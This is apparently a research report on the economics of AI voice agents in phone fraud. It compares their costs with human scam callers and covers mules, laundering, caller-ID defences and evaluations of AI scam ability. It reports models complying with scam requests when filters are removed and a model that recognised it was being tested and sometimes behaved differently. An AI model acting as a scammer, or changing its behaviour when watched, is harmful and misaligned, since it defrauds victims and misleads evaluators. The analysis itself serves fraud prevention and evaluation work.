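ViKing's cost per success leaves out most of what a criminal would have to pay for, including building the system, finding targets and turning the stolen information into money. A call counted as a success if the participant revealed an invented secret, and participants had agreed to answer the phone. If only 3.7% of calls had succeeded, as in the field experiment with recorded calls, each success would have cost up to $10.40. The real figure would be lower because calls that reach voicemail are short.

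Fang and colleagues, whose agent operated real websites, reported an average cost of under $0.75 per successful scam. The cryptocurrency transfer cost $0.12. The bank transfer cost more, at $2.51, mainly because the model had to read the code of the bank's large web pages.

These figures cover only the attempts that worked. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the 25 attempts would have cost $16.35, or $1.82 for each of the nine successes. The one successful bank transfer would have cost $12.55, including the four failed attempts. The researchers counted only what they paid for the AI model, and their pretend victim needed no persuading. With real victims, a scammer would also have to pay for many conversations that led nowhere.

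Even $12.55 is tiny compared with the £3,516 that Lloyds customers lose in an average impersonation scam. Profit depends much more on how many people a caller must talk to before one of them pays.

### Current prices

According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from late 2026, GPT-Live costs 5 cents per minute of active conversation, or $3 an hour. OpenAI charges separately for the text model that reasons and operates software in the background. Suppose the agent consults the text model once a minute, each time sending 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and receiving 200. The cheap GPT-6 Luna would add about 4 cents an hour, and the much stronger GPT-6.2 Astra about $2.88.

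Phone minutes cost little by comparison. *The Real Math of Voice Automation in Regulated Finance*, a blog post by Seiright, which sells voice automation, puts them at 0.85 to 1.4 cents each, or 51 to 84 cents an hour. That brings the total to between $3.55 and $6.70 per hour of conversation, roughly a quarter to a half of what ViKing cost.

The price of speech models has fallen even faster in the past year. *The Economics of Replacing Call Center Workers With AIs*, an online essay from 2025, put the cost of using OpenAI's speech model through the platform Vapi at $32.40 an hour. GPT-Live with GPT-6.2 Astra costs about $5.88 an hour, roughly 80% less, although the older price included Vapi's fee. The essay assumed that prices would fall by 30% a year and that most voice agents would cost no more than the world's cheapest call-centre labour by around 2030.

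The table compares the cost of an hour of conversation for an agent and for human callers, again assuming that the humans talk for half their paid time. It leaves out phone charges, which are the same for both.

| Caller | Pay per hour | Cost per hour of conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary call-centre worker, Philippines | $2.16 | $4.32 |
| Captive worker, Myanmar, 2022 | About $3.20 | About $6.40 |
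| First caller, Georgia, 2023 | $8.10 to $10.40 | $16.20 to $20.80 |
| Ordinary call-centre worker, US | $18.68 | $37.36 |
| Voice agent using GPT-Live, late 2026 | None | $3.04 to $5.88 |

If an agent is as persuasive as a human, it now costs much less than a Georgian first caller and about as much as the worst-paid workers. On these assumptions, a human would have to accept $1.50 to $2.95 per paid hour to match the agent's cost. A compound could narrow the gap with software that dials for its workers. A captive worker who talked for the whole shift would cost $3.20 per hour of conversation.

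Human callers also cost more than their wages, because they need desks and managers. Open University's *Cost Comparison of AI Receptionist vs. Human Receptionists and BPO Services* puts the hourly cost of an offshore call-centre agent at $5 to $15, well above typical wages in the Philippines or India. But AI may also cost a criminal more than its listed price. Renting the calling service ATHR, for example, costs $4,000 plus a tenth of the profits.

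### The profit model of Heiding and colleagues

Alongside their experiment with recorded scam calls, Heiding and colleagues estimate that a human caller paid US wages would lose $27 an hour. Three of the AI systems they tested, ElevenLabs, Gemini and Sesame, would earn between $1 and $3 an hour. The systems from Llama, OpenAI and Play.AI would lose money.

The researchers also estimate that building a voice phishing system would take 260 hours. At $62 an hour for a machine-learning engineer, that comes to $16,120. A system calling nonstop would recover this in 226 days with ElevenLabs, 282 with Gemini and 655 with Sesame, which implies hourly profits of about $2.97, $2.38 and $1.03.

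The long payback times understate the appeal of automation because they assume a single agent holding one conversation at a time. A gang can build the system once and run many copies. With 100 copies of the ElevenLabs agent, it would recover the $16,120 in a little over two days, if it could find enough people to call. However, a gang can't run a bank impersonation scam in the middle of the night, and a single agent that called for eight hours a day would need between 678 days and more than five years to break even.

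The estimate of 260 hours may also be too high for a simple system. Fang and colleagues wrote their agent in 1,051 lines of code, most of them for handling live speech. Buying ATHR for $4,000 would cost less upfront than building a system. If it earned the same $2.97 an hour, one agent calling nonstop would repay that price in about 62 days, after the seller's 10% cut. The hourly profit estimate is therefore more important than the development cost estimate, but it is also much less certain.

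### Replacing US wages with scam wages

The $27 loss mainly reflects high American pay, which few scam operations have to match. To recalculate the result for other wages, we need the amount the caller brings in per hour before pay, which is the model's hourly cost of an American caller minus $27.

That hourly cost can't be worked out from the $27 figure alone, but the figure narrows the range. The cost probably isn't the ordinary US call-centre wage of $18.68, because then even an unpaid caller would lose more than $8 an hour. In an online comment, Heiding said that a Filipino worker earning $2 an hour would still be more profitable than the AI voice models. If that claim is based on the same profit calculation, the worker must bring in more than about $5 an hour to beat ElevenLabs' profit of $2.97. The American caller would then cost more than about $32 an hour.

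The table shows the results for three possible costs. The break-even wage is the pay at which a human caller earns the same profit as the ElevenLabs agent.

| Assumed cost of a US caller | Takings before pay | Profit if paid $3 an hour | Profit if paid $9 an hour | Break-even wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $32 | $5 | $2 | −$4 | About $2 |
| $35 | $8 | $5 | −$1 | About $5 |
| $40 | $13 | $10 | $4 | About $10 |

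In the middle row, a compound would earn more from a captive worker at $3 an hour than from the AI, while a Georgian call centre would earn more from the AI. Each dollar cut from the agent's hourly cost lowers the break-even wage by a dollar. Heiding expected AI to overtake the $2 worker "in the coming years", but at OpenAI's current prices this may happen sooner.

AI has a larger advantage in email than in phone calls. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier version of the email study, estimates that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Heiding says AI phishing is more cost-efficient than even scammers in lower-income countries. One likely reason is that AI can research and write an email far faster than a person can, while a phone call takes about as long for an AI as for a person.

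### From saying yes to paying

The experiment measured whether people said they would comply, so any estimate of profit has to convert those answers into payments. If 16.5% of calls had each brought in the average Lloyds loss of £3,516, the average call would have brought in about £580. A caller who brings in $8 an hour from ten calls gets 80 cents per call. The model's small profits must therefore rest on an assumption that very few of the people who said they would comply would pay, or that they would pay very little.

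These profit estimates still depend heavily on the assumed payment rate. If the ElevenLabs system cost $3.50 an hour to run, a profit of $2.97 would require $6.47 in revenue. If the real payment rate were a tenth of what the model assumes, the system would bring in only 65 cents an hour and lose $2.85. It would then be profitable only if it cost less than 65 cents an hour to run, far below current prices. A human caller who had brought in $8 an hour would bring in 80 cents, less than even captive workers cost.

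The same test on the invented example from the start of this section gives a similar result. If one call in 2,000 ended in payment instead of one in 200, ten calls would bring in $1.50 after other costs. Both callers would then lose money, the voice agent $2.50 an hour and the human $8.50.

The model could also greatly underestimate profit. The Georgian call centre A.K. Group took in about $147,000 per worker per year, or roughly $71 per paid hour. That is about nine times the $8 in the middle row of the table, and would cover an ordinary American call-centre wage several times over, though A.K. Group had other costs too. It called people who had answered an advertisement, and its closers kept taking money from them for months. The model assumes one cold call and one payment, so it leaves out much of what makes these operations profitable.

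An AI that replaced only A.K. Group's first callers could benefit from the same leads and closers, so it could earn much more than $3 an hour even if an agent working alone would lose money.

### When the AI persuades fewer people

The comparison of hourly costs so far assumes that humans and agents are equally persuasive. If the agent persuades fewer people, the break-even wage is the agent's hourly cost plus the revenue it loses per hour compared with a human. In the invented example, an agent that persuaded one person in 250 would bring in $5 less per hour than a human who persuaded one in 200. The break-even wage would rise from $4 to $9, so an operation that could hire people that persuasive for $8 an hour would make more money with them than with the agent.

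Evidence from lawful calls suggests that this gap can be real. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied calls asking borrowers to repay overdue loans, using a randomized experiment and a comparison of borrowers on either side of a cut-off. AI callers were substantially less effective than humans. Having a human take over on the sixth day closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those called only by humans, and they were more likely to miss later payments.

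This is one of the few studies in which people had to pay real money after a phone call. Its results may apply poorly to current agents, because it appeared in March 2025 and the technology has improved a great deal since. The borrowers also actually owed the money. They may have felt more embarrassed about breaking a promise to a person than to an AI, and such embarrassment matters less in a scam that relies on panic.

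When each victim is worth more, an agent that is less persuasive than a human loses the operation more money. If a closer brings in $500 an hour, an agent that brings in 5% less loses the operation $25 an hour, which would be more than a first caller's hourly wage. This helps explain why an operation might automate its lowest-paid workers first, even though its closers are paid far more.

### Why scammers avoid people who won't pay

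Many scam emails mention Nigeria, even though the country is notorious for this kind of fraud. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) argues that this helps the scammer. Sending another million emails costs almost nothing, but someone has to answer the replies. *Why Nigeria?* (StatsChat, 2012) explains that some people reply but then realise it is a scam and drop out without paying, and that the time spent on them is the scammer's largest cost.

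Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, compares people who reply to a scam email but never pay to false positives in a medical test. The scammer can't tell in advance who will pay. A believable email attracts many replies from people who will eventually see through it. An absurd one puts most of them off at the start, so those who reply are unusually credulous. The scammer loses some possible victims this way but wastes far less time.

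The problem gets worse when potential victims are rare. Herley shows that if the share of people who could be scammed falls tenfold, the number of victims a scammer finds can fall a thousandfold. There are a tenth as many victims, and the scammer has to be so selective that the share of them they reach is a hundredth of what it was. A scammer also needs to find many victims to learn how to recognise them, but the search isn't profitable unless they already can.

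Voice agents reduce the cost of a false positive. A group of people is worth calling if the average takings per call, pLk, exceed the full cost of a call, c + w/n. In the invented example, a call costs $1.10 with a human ($1 of labour and 10 cents of other costs) and 50 cents with an agent. Since the operation keeps $500 from each victim, at least one person in 455 must pay to cover the cost of calling with a human, or one in 1,000 with an agent.

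Suppose a gang has three lists of people, and that humans and agents are equally persuasive.

| List | Share who would pay | Victims if the gang calls everyone | Takings per call | Profit per call, human | Profit per call, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people | 1 in 100 | 10 | $5.00 | $3.90 | $4.50 |
| 10,000 people | 1 in 500 | 20 | $1.00 | −$0.10 | $0.50 |
| 100,000 people | 1 in 2,000 | 50 | $0.25 | −$0.85 | −$0.25 |

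With human callers, the gang would call only the first list, defraud ten people and earn $3,900. With agents no more persuasive than those callers, it would also call the second list, and across both lists it would defraud 30 people and earn $9,500.

The third list would become profitable if the full cost of a call fell below 25 cents. If other costs stayed at 10 cents, the agent would have to cost less than $1.50 an hour. The gang would then defraud 80 people. How much real fraud would grow depends on how many people are in each group, which nobody has measured. Other costs could also rise with the number of calls, for example if phone companies blocked the gang's numbers more quickly.

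Cheaper conversations also give scammers less reason to screen out sceptical people. A gang that pays human callers may prefer an opening so crude that only the most trusting people stay on the line. With a voice agent, it can afford to tell a more plausible story that keeps more people talking, including many who will never pay. Someone like Ruth Hallam, who would hang up on an obvious fraud, might spend several minutes listening to a convincing one.

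The same change weakens scam-baiting, a defence in which someone pretends to be a victim to waste a scammer's time. *Game of Phones* (2026) tested language models in this role and estimated that running DeepSeek, the best performer, would cost 10 to 30 cents per conversation. Half an hour with such a decoy would cost the gang $5 if it paid a caller $10 an hour, but $2 if it used a voice agent at $4 an hour. The gang would also lose fewer chances to reach real victims, because it could start another copy of the agent while the first was talking to the decoy.

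## What limits the number of victims once talking is cheap

With voice agents at 50 cents a call, the gang in the last example could afford to call a second list of 10,000 people whom human callers would have skipped. To find victims among them, it would also need their details, a phone network that delivers the calls, people who answer, closers for the bigger scams, and a way to keep the money. AI makes some of these easier to get, but none has become as cheap as the calls themselves.

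### Target data

Finding phone numbers to call is not an obstacle. Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues (2026) note in *Robocalls* that the world has more mobile subscriptions than people. Data breaches already supply many of the details that make a caller sound genuine.

The number of victims is also limited by the supply of good leads. The Georgian call centre A.K. Group rang people who had already answered an advertisement, and only about one in 14 of them made a first deposit. AI can research the people on a raw list, as it did in the email experiment by Heiding and colleagues, and help criminals pick the best prospects. But this mostly helps them find susceptible people sooner, without increasing how many such people there are.

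Some of the things a scam requires now cost far more than conversation. Gressel and colleagues report that compound workers often set up social media profiles with identity documents that cost $70 to $100. At OpenAI's current prices, the same money would buy 12 to 17 hours of conversation from a strong voice agent.

### Calls that get through

Americans received just over 4.35 billion robocalls in July 2026, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026), which cites the call-blocking company YouMail. Telemarketing and suspected scams made up 49%, and the rest included calls such as payment reminders. The annual total has barely changed in years. Telecompetitor reports 50 to 55 billion a year for the past five years, and YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) reports 48.7 billion for the latest 12 months, the lowest 12-month total since November 2022.

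Dialling was already very cheap throughout this period, partly because phone companies don't charge for unanswered calls. If price had been the main limit on robocalls, the total should have kept rising, but it stayed flat. The number of unwanted calls may still have grown within that total. Altwlkany and colleagues cite a count of 2.56 billion robocalls a month in 2025, the highest since 2019, and that count seems to leave out reminders and other wanted calls.

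Voice agents may not add to these totals, because a gang can keep its recordings and use agents only for people who respond. In ComNews' *Как ИИ масштабирует телефонное мошенничество в России* (2026), the AI systems architect Evgeny Orlov argues that Russian scammers do this. He says they make mass calls with simple programs that play recorded answers, and save live AI conversation for chosen targets because they pay for every minute of it. Orlov gives no count of either kind of call in this opinion piece.

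The price difference may not deter scammers for long. Suppose people answered 14% of the 2.13 billion telemarketing and suspected scam calls in July, and an agent spoke to each of them for a minute. At 5 cents a minute, that would cost about $15 million. Americans reported losing $1.1 billion to phone fraud in 2025, or about $92 million a month, so using live AI for every answered call would cost about a sixth of reported losses. That is a significant expense, but scammers could afford it if the agent persuaded noticeably more people than a recording.

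### Caller-ID authentication and blocking

Falsified caller ID makes a scam more believable, and the US phone industry has a system called STIR/SHAKEN to prevent it. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules from the US communications regulator, describes how it works. The caller's phone company attaches a digital signature and a grade to the call. An A means the company knows the customer and vouches for their right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but can't vouch for the number, and a C means it knows only where the call entered its network. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the result to block or label the call.

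The system works only on internet-based phone networks, so a call that crosses older equipment can lose its signature. Altwlkany and colleagues add that it can't fully authenticate calls from abroad. That is a large gap in countries such as Japan, where about 80% of fraud calls in the first half of 2025 were international.

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls received by the software company's customers arrived with a signature, up from 38.0% in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025). But a good grade is only modest evidence that a caller is honest. Robocalls made up 1.6% of calls graded A, 3.8% of those graded B and 7.8% of those graded C. Among the ten phone companies with the highest share of robocalls, 71% of signed calls carried an A.

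Even a perfect signature would show only that the caller had a right to use the number. A scammer who rents a real number can legitimately get an A grade. TNS, a telecoms services company, says SIM boxes have also weakened trust in the grades, probably because a call from a real SIM card looks like a call from an ordinary subscriber. Authentication would stop a criminal from displaying the number of Ruth Hallam's bank, but not from calling her from another number and claiming to be the bank. A persuasive agent might succeed without displaying the bank's number, so better conversation could partly offset the effect of authentication.

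The FCC wants to cut off phone companies that carry illegal calls, require more evidence before a company gives a call an A, and close the exemptions. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC also voted in November to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers. These measures would make working phone lines harder to get, which affects a gang with 1,000 agents more than one with ten callers. A gang that makes more calls also uses up its numbers sooner, because phone companies block numbers with suspicious calling patterns.

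Phone companies elsewhere block large numbers of calls. SK Telecom, South Korea's largest carrier, reported blocking 250 million spam and scam calls in 2025, and China's police reported intercepting 2.75 billion fraudulent calls in 2023. In Russia, analysts at the carrier MTS counted 3.17 billion blocked calls in 2025, though Sberbank, the country's largest bank, still reports about 5 million scam calls a day. These totals are a poor measure of success because a blocked call costs the scammer nothing. If scammers respond by dialling twice as often, the number of blocked calls can double without protecting anyone new.

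Losses are a better measure. Altwlkany and colleagues report that voice phishing losses in South Korea rose 14.1% in 2024, while the average loss per case doubled. If both changes happened over the same year, the number of cases must have fallen by about 43%. Criminals may have made up for finding fewer victims by taking more from each, so defences that reduce the number of victims won't necessarily reduce the money stolen.

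Phones can also warn their owners. WBAP's *Illegal Robocalls Still Hit Billions A Year* (2026) reports that in September the FCC published guides to switching on the blocking tools offered by iPhones, Android phones and the three big US carriers, which suggests that many people hadn't done so. Some newer systems listen to the call itself. In an experiment on this idea, *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) had people watch a simulated call from a fake prosecutor, some with AI alerts and some without. Participants sat in a conference room with the scammer's words on a screen. Ruth would be holding her phone to her ear, where she couldn't see an alert. Even if she noticed one, a caller who had already frightened her might talk her out of believing it.

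### People who answer

Most people don't answer numbers they don't recognise. In Hiya's *Eroding trust is crippling the voice channel* (2026), a survey of more than 12,000 people in six countries, only 14% said they answer such calls immediately, while 28% said they reject them and 41% said they wait to see if the caller leaves a voicemail. Hiya sells products that identify callers, and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the true share who answer immediately could be higher. Still, the survey result is consistent with the field experiment by Tu and colleagues, in which most calls reached voicemail.

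If 14% of people answer and one conversation in 200 ends in a payment, a gang has to dial about 1,430 numbers for each victim. If the answer rate halved, it would have to dial about 2,860. The cost of conversation per victim wouldn't change, because the agents would talk for no longer than before and unanswered calls would be free. But the gang would use up its target lists and phone numbers twice as fast.

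AI does little to make people more likely to answer the phone. It helps more when the victim calls the scammer, as with ATHR, because a voice agent can take calls at any hour without a paid worker sitting idle between them.

### Money mules

The classic case for cash-out as the main limit dates from 2011. In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, Florêncio and Herley argue that thieves had far more bank passwords than they could use, because they lacked money mules to cash out the accounts.

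The argument starts from a US rule that limits a customer's liability for an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50. Most banks go further and refund everything. If a password were enough to send money in a way that nobody could trace or reverse, any dishonest customer could send their own savings to a secret account, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks couldn't survive that, so transfers that need only a password must be traceable or reversible, which means a thief who has only a stolen password can't keep the money.

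A thief can use a mule to turn a reversible transfer into an irreversible one. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the thief sends $9,000 from the victim's account to a mule, who has answered an advertisement for what looks like a job. The mule keeps $900 as commission and irreversibly wires $8,100 to the thief. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule, who loses $8,100. The thief has in effect robbed the mule, using the stolen password only to make the job look real.

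Banks soon freeze a mule's account, so thieves constantly need new ones. Florêncio and Herley cite an estimate that stolen credentials outnumbered the available mules by as much as 10,000 to one. They also note that criminals offered stolen logins for at most about 5% of the money in the accounts, which suggests that emptying the account was the hard part. The abstract of a related paper, *Phishing and Money Mules*, calls mule recruitment the "true bottleneck" in online fraud.

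The 10,000-to-one figure deserves caution because it was a security company's upper estimate from 2010. The prices are only what sellers asked for, and Florêncio and Herley warn that nobody had observed an actual sale. Their argument covers passwords stolen from US consumers, and they don't claim it applies elsewhere.

It applies only partly to Ruth, who makes the transfers herself. Her bank can see that she sent the money, so she can't deny sending it as easily as someone whose password was stolen. The criminals still need mules, because they have to move the money before a bank freezes it and can't receive it in their own names.

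Suppose voice agents found 1,000 victims like Ruth, each making three transfers. If every mule account took five transfers before a bank froze it, the gang would need 600 accounts. Paying the owners $500 each would cost $300,000, a small part of the £9.2 million stolen. The gang would have more trouble finding 600 people willing to lend an account, and then another 600 for the next 1,000 victims.

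AI could ease this shortage too. Recruiting a mule is mostly conversation, often about a fake job, so an agent that can persuade victims could probably recruit mules. Forgery tools like ProKYC may let criminals open accounts without recruiting anyone. There is no good evidence yet on how many usable accounts either method would supply.

### Cryptocurrency laundering networks

Cryptocurrency weakens Florêncio and Herley's argument more than AI does. A cryptocurrency payment is already hard to reverse, so the thief doesn't need a mule to make it irreversible. The thief still has to hide where the cryptocurrency came from and convert it into ordinary money.

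An industry has grown up to launder criminals' money. Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports Chainalysis estimates that criminals laundered over $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, and that Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it. Those networks had nearly 1,800 active wallets, up from a handful a few years earlier, and handled an average of about $9 million per wallet that year. By comparison, Florêncio and Herley quote an estimate that a typical mule was worth just under $10,000 to the criminals.

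One person or network can use many wallets, so this comparison exaggerates the difference. The $82 billion also includes money from crimes other than scams. But such rapid growth suggests that laundering capacity can expand when there is enough stolen money to pay for it. A fixed supply of mules is therefore a poor assumption for a multi-year forecast, at least for scams that pay out in cryptocurrency.

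Laundering could still limit fraud by becoming more expensive. If voice agents brought in more stolen money than launderers could handle, the launderers could charge more than the 20% they usually took from Neo Lu's syndicate. In the earlier example, the gang kept half of each $1,000 payment, so each call to the second list cost 50 cents and earned $1 after cash-out. If cash-out took three-quarters of each payment, those calls would only break even, and the gang would have no reason to call the extra 10,000 people.

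### Payment checks, delays and refunds

Banks can also stop the money before it reaches a mule. British banks check whether the name a customer types matches the name on the receiving account, and eurozone banks have had to offer a similar check since October 2025. The check works well against a caller who gives a false account name, but less well in a safe-account scam, where the caller can explain a mismatch in advance.

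A delay is harder for a scammer to explain away. Since late 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have good reason to suspect fraud. Panic fades in that time, and Ruth might mention the call to a friend. Voice agents would reduce this protection a little, because they could ring her every few hours to keep her frightened at almost no cost, while a human caller would have to spend that time on one victim.

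Since October 2024, British banks have also had to reimburse most people tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. The rule gives the receiving bank a strong reason to find mule accounts, though it doesn't take money from the scammer directly and might make customers who expect a refund less careful. It also creates the problem that Florêncio and Herley describe, because banks refund payments they can't always recover and a dishonest customer could fake a scam. Banks therefore have to block more payments or investigate more claims.

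It is hard to tell how much any of these measures has achieved. UK Finance's count of bank and police impersonation cases has fallen sharply since 2021, but over those years banks introduced several other defences besides warning customers. Comparing banks that delayed similar payments for different lengths of time would be more informative.

American victims have less protection when they make the payment themselves. The Associated Press article *Scams in the U.S. Are at a Record High* (2026) reports that most get no help, although Congress and the Trump administration are considering new options. If voice agents make it profitable to call more countries, the first additional victims would probably be in countries like the United States, where banks lose less from a scam.

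### What the 87/13 labour split implies

The other limit is the number of closers. Of the roughly 300 staff in the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 87% held scripted conversations and 13% did specialist work such as closing and laundering. A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much more such an operation could do if AI took over the conversations.

Suppose each victim needs a fixed amount of both kinds of work, and that AI makes conversation *s* times as productive. If the total workforce stays the same and people can move freely between jobs, output rises by this factor:

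output multiple = 1 / (0.13 + 0.87/s)

Programmers use the same formula, Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it. Here the formula gives about 1.8 if the productivity of conversation doubles, about 4.6 (1/0.217) if it rises tenfold (*s* = 10), and about 7.7 (1/0.13) if conversation needs no workers at all.

However, if specialists are fully occupied and the operation can't find more, it can dismiss most of its conversation workers but can't process any more victims.

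| Case | Conversation staff | Specialists | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 261 | 39 | 1 |
| Conversation ten times as productive, no new specialists | 26 | 39 | 1 |
| Conversation ten times as productive, staff move freely | 120 | 180 | 4.6 |
| Conversation needs no staff, everyone becomes a specialist | 0 | 300 | 7.7 |

The larger multiples are unrealistic given the current staff. To reach a multiple of 4.6, about 140 people who now copy messages from a script would have to become competent closers, launderers, managers or programmers. Many of them are trafficking victims whom the bosses wouldn't trust with money. The ceiling of 7.7 assumes a workforce of fixed size, so an operation that hired more specialists or automated their work could exceed it.

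The split could also lead us to underestimate how many victims the operation could handle. It counts people rather than hours, and the specialists may have had time to spare. If they were busy for only three-quarters of their shifts, the operation could handle a third more victims without hiring anyone. Some of the 13% also do work that doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims. One technician can maintain a fake investment site for 1,000 victims nearly as easily as for 100.

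The numbers come from one division that defrauds people by text over weeks. Ruth's caller needs no separate closer, so the 13% is almost no help in estimating the limit for safe-account scams. The calculation also assumes unlimited targets and unlimited capacity to cash out. It helps explain why an operation that automates 87% of its jobs won't necessarily find 7.7 times as many victims, but it can't be used to forecast the actual number.

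### Saturation and public distrust

Scammers also compete with each other for the same people. Florêncio and Herley compare password theft to overgrazing on common land. Anyone can join in, so new thieves keep arriving until they earn, on average, no more than they could elsewhere. The money available to steal also shrinks as banks and the public respond.

If ten gangs use voice agents to call the same list, they will annoy the people on it ten times as often without finding ten times as many victims. If callers tried each of America's roughly 260 million adults once, 14% answered, and one conversation in 200 ended in payment, there would be about 182,000 victims. A second round would probably produce fewer, since the most easily persuaded people would already have lost money or learned to be careful. Some victims do pay again, however, which makes lists of past victims valuable.

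Distrust of phone calls is already growing. Telecompetitor (2026) reports that 34% of people in Hiya's survey had lost trust in phone calls over the previous year because of scams, and that Americans received an average of ten unwanted calls a week. Some of this distrust protects people, but it also makes it harder for a real bank to reach customers about fraud, and that harm wouldn't appear in any count of victims.

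In Hiya's *Survey* (2026), 15% of respondents said they had lost money to a phone scam in the past year, which would mean about 39 million victims if it were true of American adults. WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026) gives an average loss of $3,973 for scam-call victims in the first half of 2026. At that average, 39 million victims would lose about $155 billion a year, roughly 140 times the $1.1 billion Americans reported for 2025. Part of the gap may exist because many victims never report a scam and those who do have probably lost more than most, but its size suggests that the survey overstates the problem. If the 15% were accurate, scammers would already have reached a large part of the public, leaving less room for voice agents to add victims.

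### Operations without a compound

A gang that doesn't need a building full of workers is harder for police to find. Gressel and colleagues identified over 500 suspected scam compounds in Southeast Asia and expect raids to push syndicates towards AI. An operation that survives for two years instead of one finds twice as many victims, even if it is no better at persuading them.

The security company Human Security bought and examined a "phone farm", a set of phones that one person controls with software, and estimated that running a scam operation this way costs $2,790 a month (Muncaster, 2026, *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem*). That is less than the pay of two first callers in Georgia. The company argues that AI could replace compounds of coerced workers with "a subscription and a prompt".

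Human Security's claim goes further than the evidence. The kit is for running fake accounts and text chats, and its price doesn't include closers or money laundering. The company also sells protection against automated fraud. Its claim is more convincing for new, small gangs than for existing scam compounds, whose bosses already have workers they barely pay.

Lower exposure to police may also matter less than it seems. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that police catch fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators. If the risk is that low, most operations have little to gain from reducing it further. Large compounds in countries where police have started raiding them would gain the most, but police could still trace a gang without a compound through its bank accounts and phone lines.

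### Three scenarios

The effect of voice agents on the number of victims depends on which stage of the fraud has the least capacity. Suppose the first callers in the invented call centre from earlier can find 120 people a month who are willing to pay, its closers can handle 100, and its launderers can process payments from 150. The centre then defrauds 100 people a month, because its closers can't handle more.

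| Monthly limit | Today | AI replaces the callers | AI opens new targets and languages | AI also automates closing and cash-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing people the callers can find | 120 | 120 | 400 | 300 |
| Victims the closers can handle | 100 | 100 | 200 | No practical limit |
| Victims whose payments it can cash out | 150 | 150 | 150 | 450 |
| Victims defrauded | 100 | 100 | 150 | 300 |

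If AI only replaces the callers, the number of victims stays at 100. The centre saves $64,000 a month in pay and spends about $20,000 on voice agents, assuming the agents talk for half the hours its callers worked. Its wage bill falls by about 30%. The bosses might keep the money or use it to hire closers from rivals, which would mostly shift victims between gangs rather than create new ones. Current prices and the sale of services such as ATHR make this scenario plausible today.

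In the next scenario, the agents call lists that weren't worth a human caller's time, in languages nobody at the centre speaks. Gressel and colleagues found that compound workers already use ChatGPT to write in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. The centre also doubles its number of closers, perhaps with AI to translate. It could now persuade 200 people, but its launderers can handle only 150, so the number of victims rises by half. The new victims may also lose less each, because the centre had been skipping the poorest people and the lists that cost the most to call.

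The last scenario assumes that agents can close a scam reliably and that automated accounts or larger laundering networks triple the centre's cash-out capacity. The number of victims is then limited by how many people will answer and believe the caller. That number is 300 here instead of 400, because the scenario also assumes that other gangs have done the same and a quarter of the willing people have stopped answering. Victims triple to 300, although the centre could have taken money from 450. This scenario has the weakest support, since no study has tested automated cash-out and compounds still leave closing to senior specialists. A safe-account gang needs no closer, so it is nearer to this scenario than an investment call centre is.

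## Tests that would measure the added risk

The three scenarios for the call centre are based on different guesses about how much a voice agent can do without human help. A good test could replace some of those guesses with measurements. To measure the added risk, it would have to compare agents with the callers criminals already use and record the cost of each successful fraud. Common tests of AI fraud leave out the comparison, the cost, or both.

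### What the common tests show

In the simplest test, researchers ask a model to help with a scam and record whether it refuses. This measures a product's safeguards, not the model's skill at fraud. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Muse Spark complied with 68.8% of requests to act as a scammer without the finished product's filters and at most 0.4% with them, although its abilities were the same. Criminals can also avoid a well-protected product by choosing another model, such as the open-weight DeepSeek V3, which complied every time.

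Tests with simulated victims measure skill more directly. Charlemagne Labs built one for Meta with 852 scenarios. In each, the model under test plays a scammer and exchanges messages with a second model that plays a sceptical victim. A judge model rates how believable the scammer was, how consistent it was, and for how many of five turns its story stayed plausible. The score, from 0 to 100, is the geometric mean of the three ratings, so a convincing style can't make up for a contradictory story.

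This kind of test is cheap enough to repeat for every new model, but no real person hears a voice or hands over money. A simulated victim may also accept or reject different claims than a real person would. Badhe's scripted victims had the same weakness.

The scores can also be hard to compare over time. Muse Spark scored 57.3 in April 2026, but its successor scored 5.1 in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), published in July. Meta doesn't explain the drop. The newer model did better on several hacking tests, so it probably hadn't lost its ability to deceive. More refusals or a change in scoring seem more likely explanations.

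Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may then behave differently. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had examined before. Meta followed up and found that this affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which tested dangerous abilities.

Ratings of recorded calls, like those Bhatti et al. and Heiding et al. collected, come from real listeners and can isolate the effect of one feature, such as the voice. But listeners can't question the caller, and those who say they would pay don't lose any money.

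Tests with a cooperative victim, like the 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues, reveal technical failures well but don't measure how many people would hang up.

None of these tests measures uplift, because none compares an agent's results and costs with those of an experienced scam caller. For example, if an agent's price halved but its performance stayed the same, its scores would not reflect the change.

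### Who tests for fraud now

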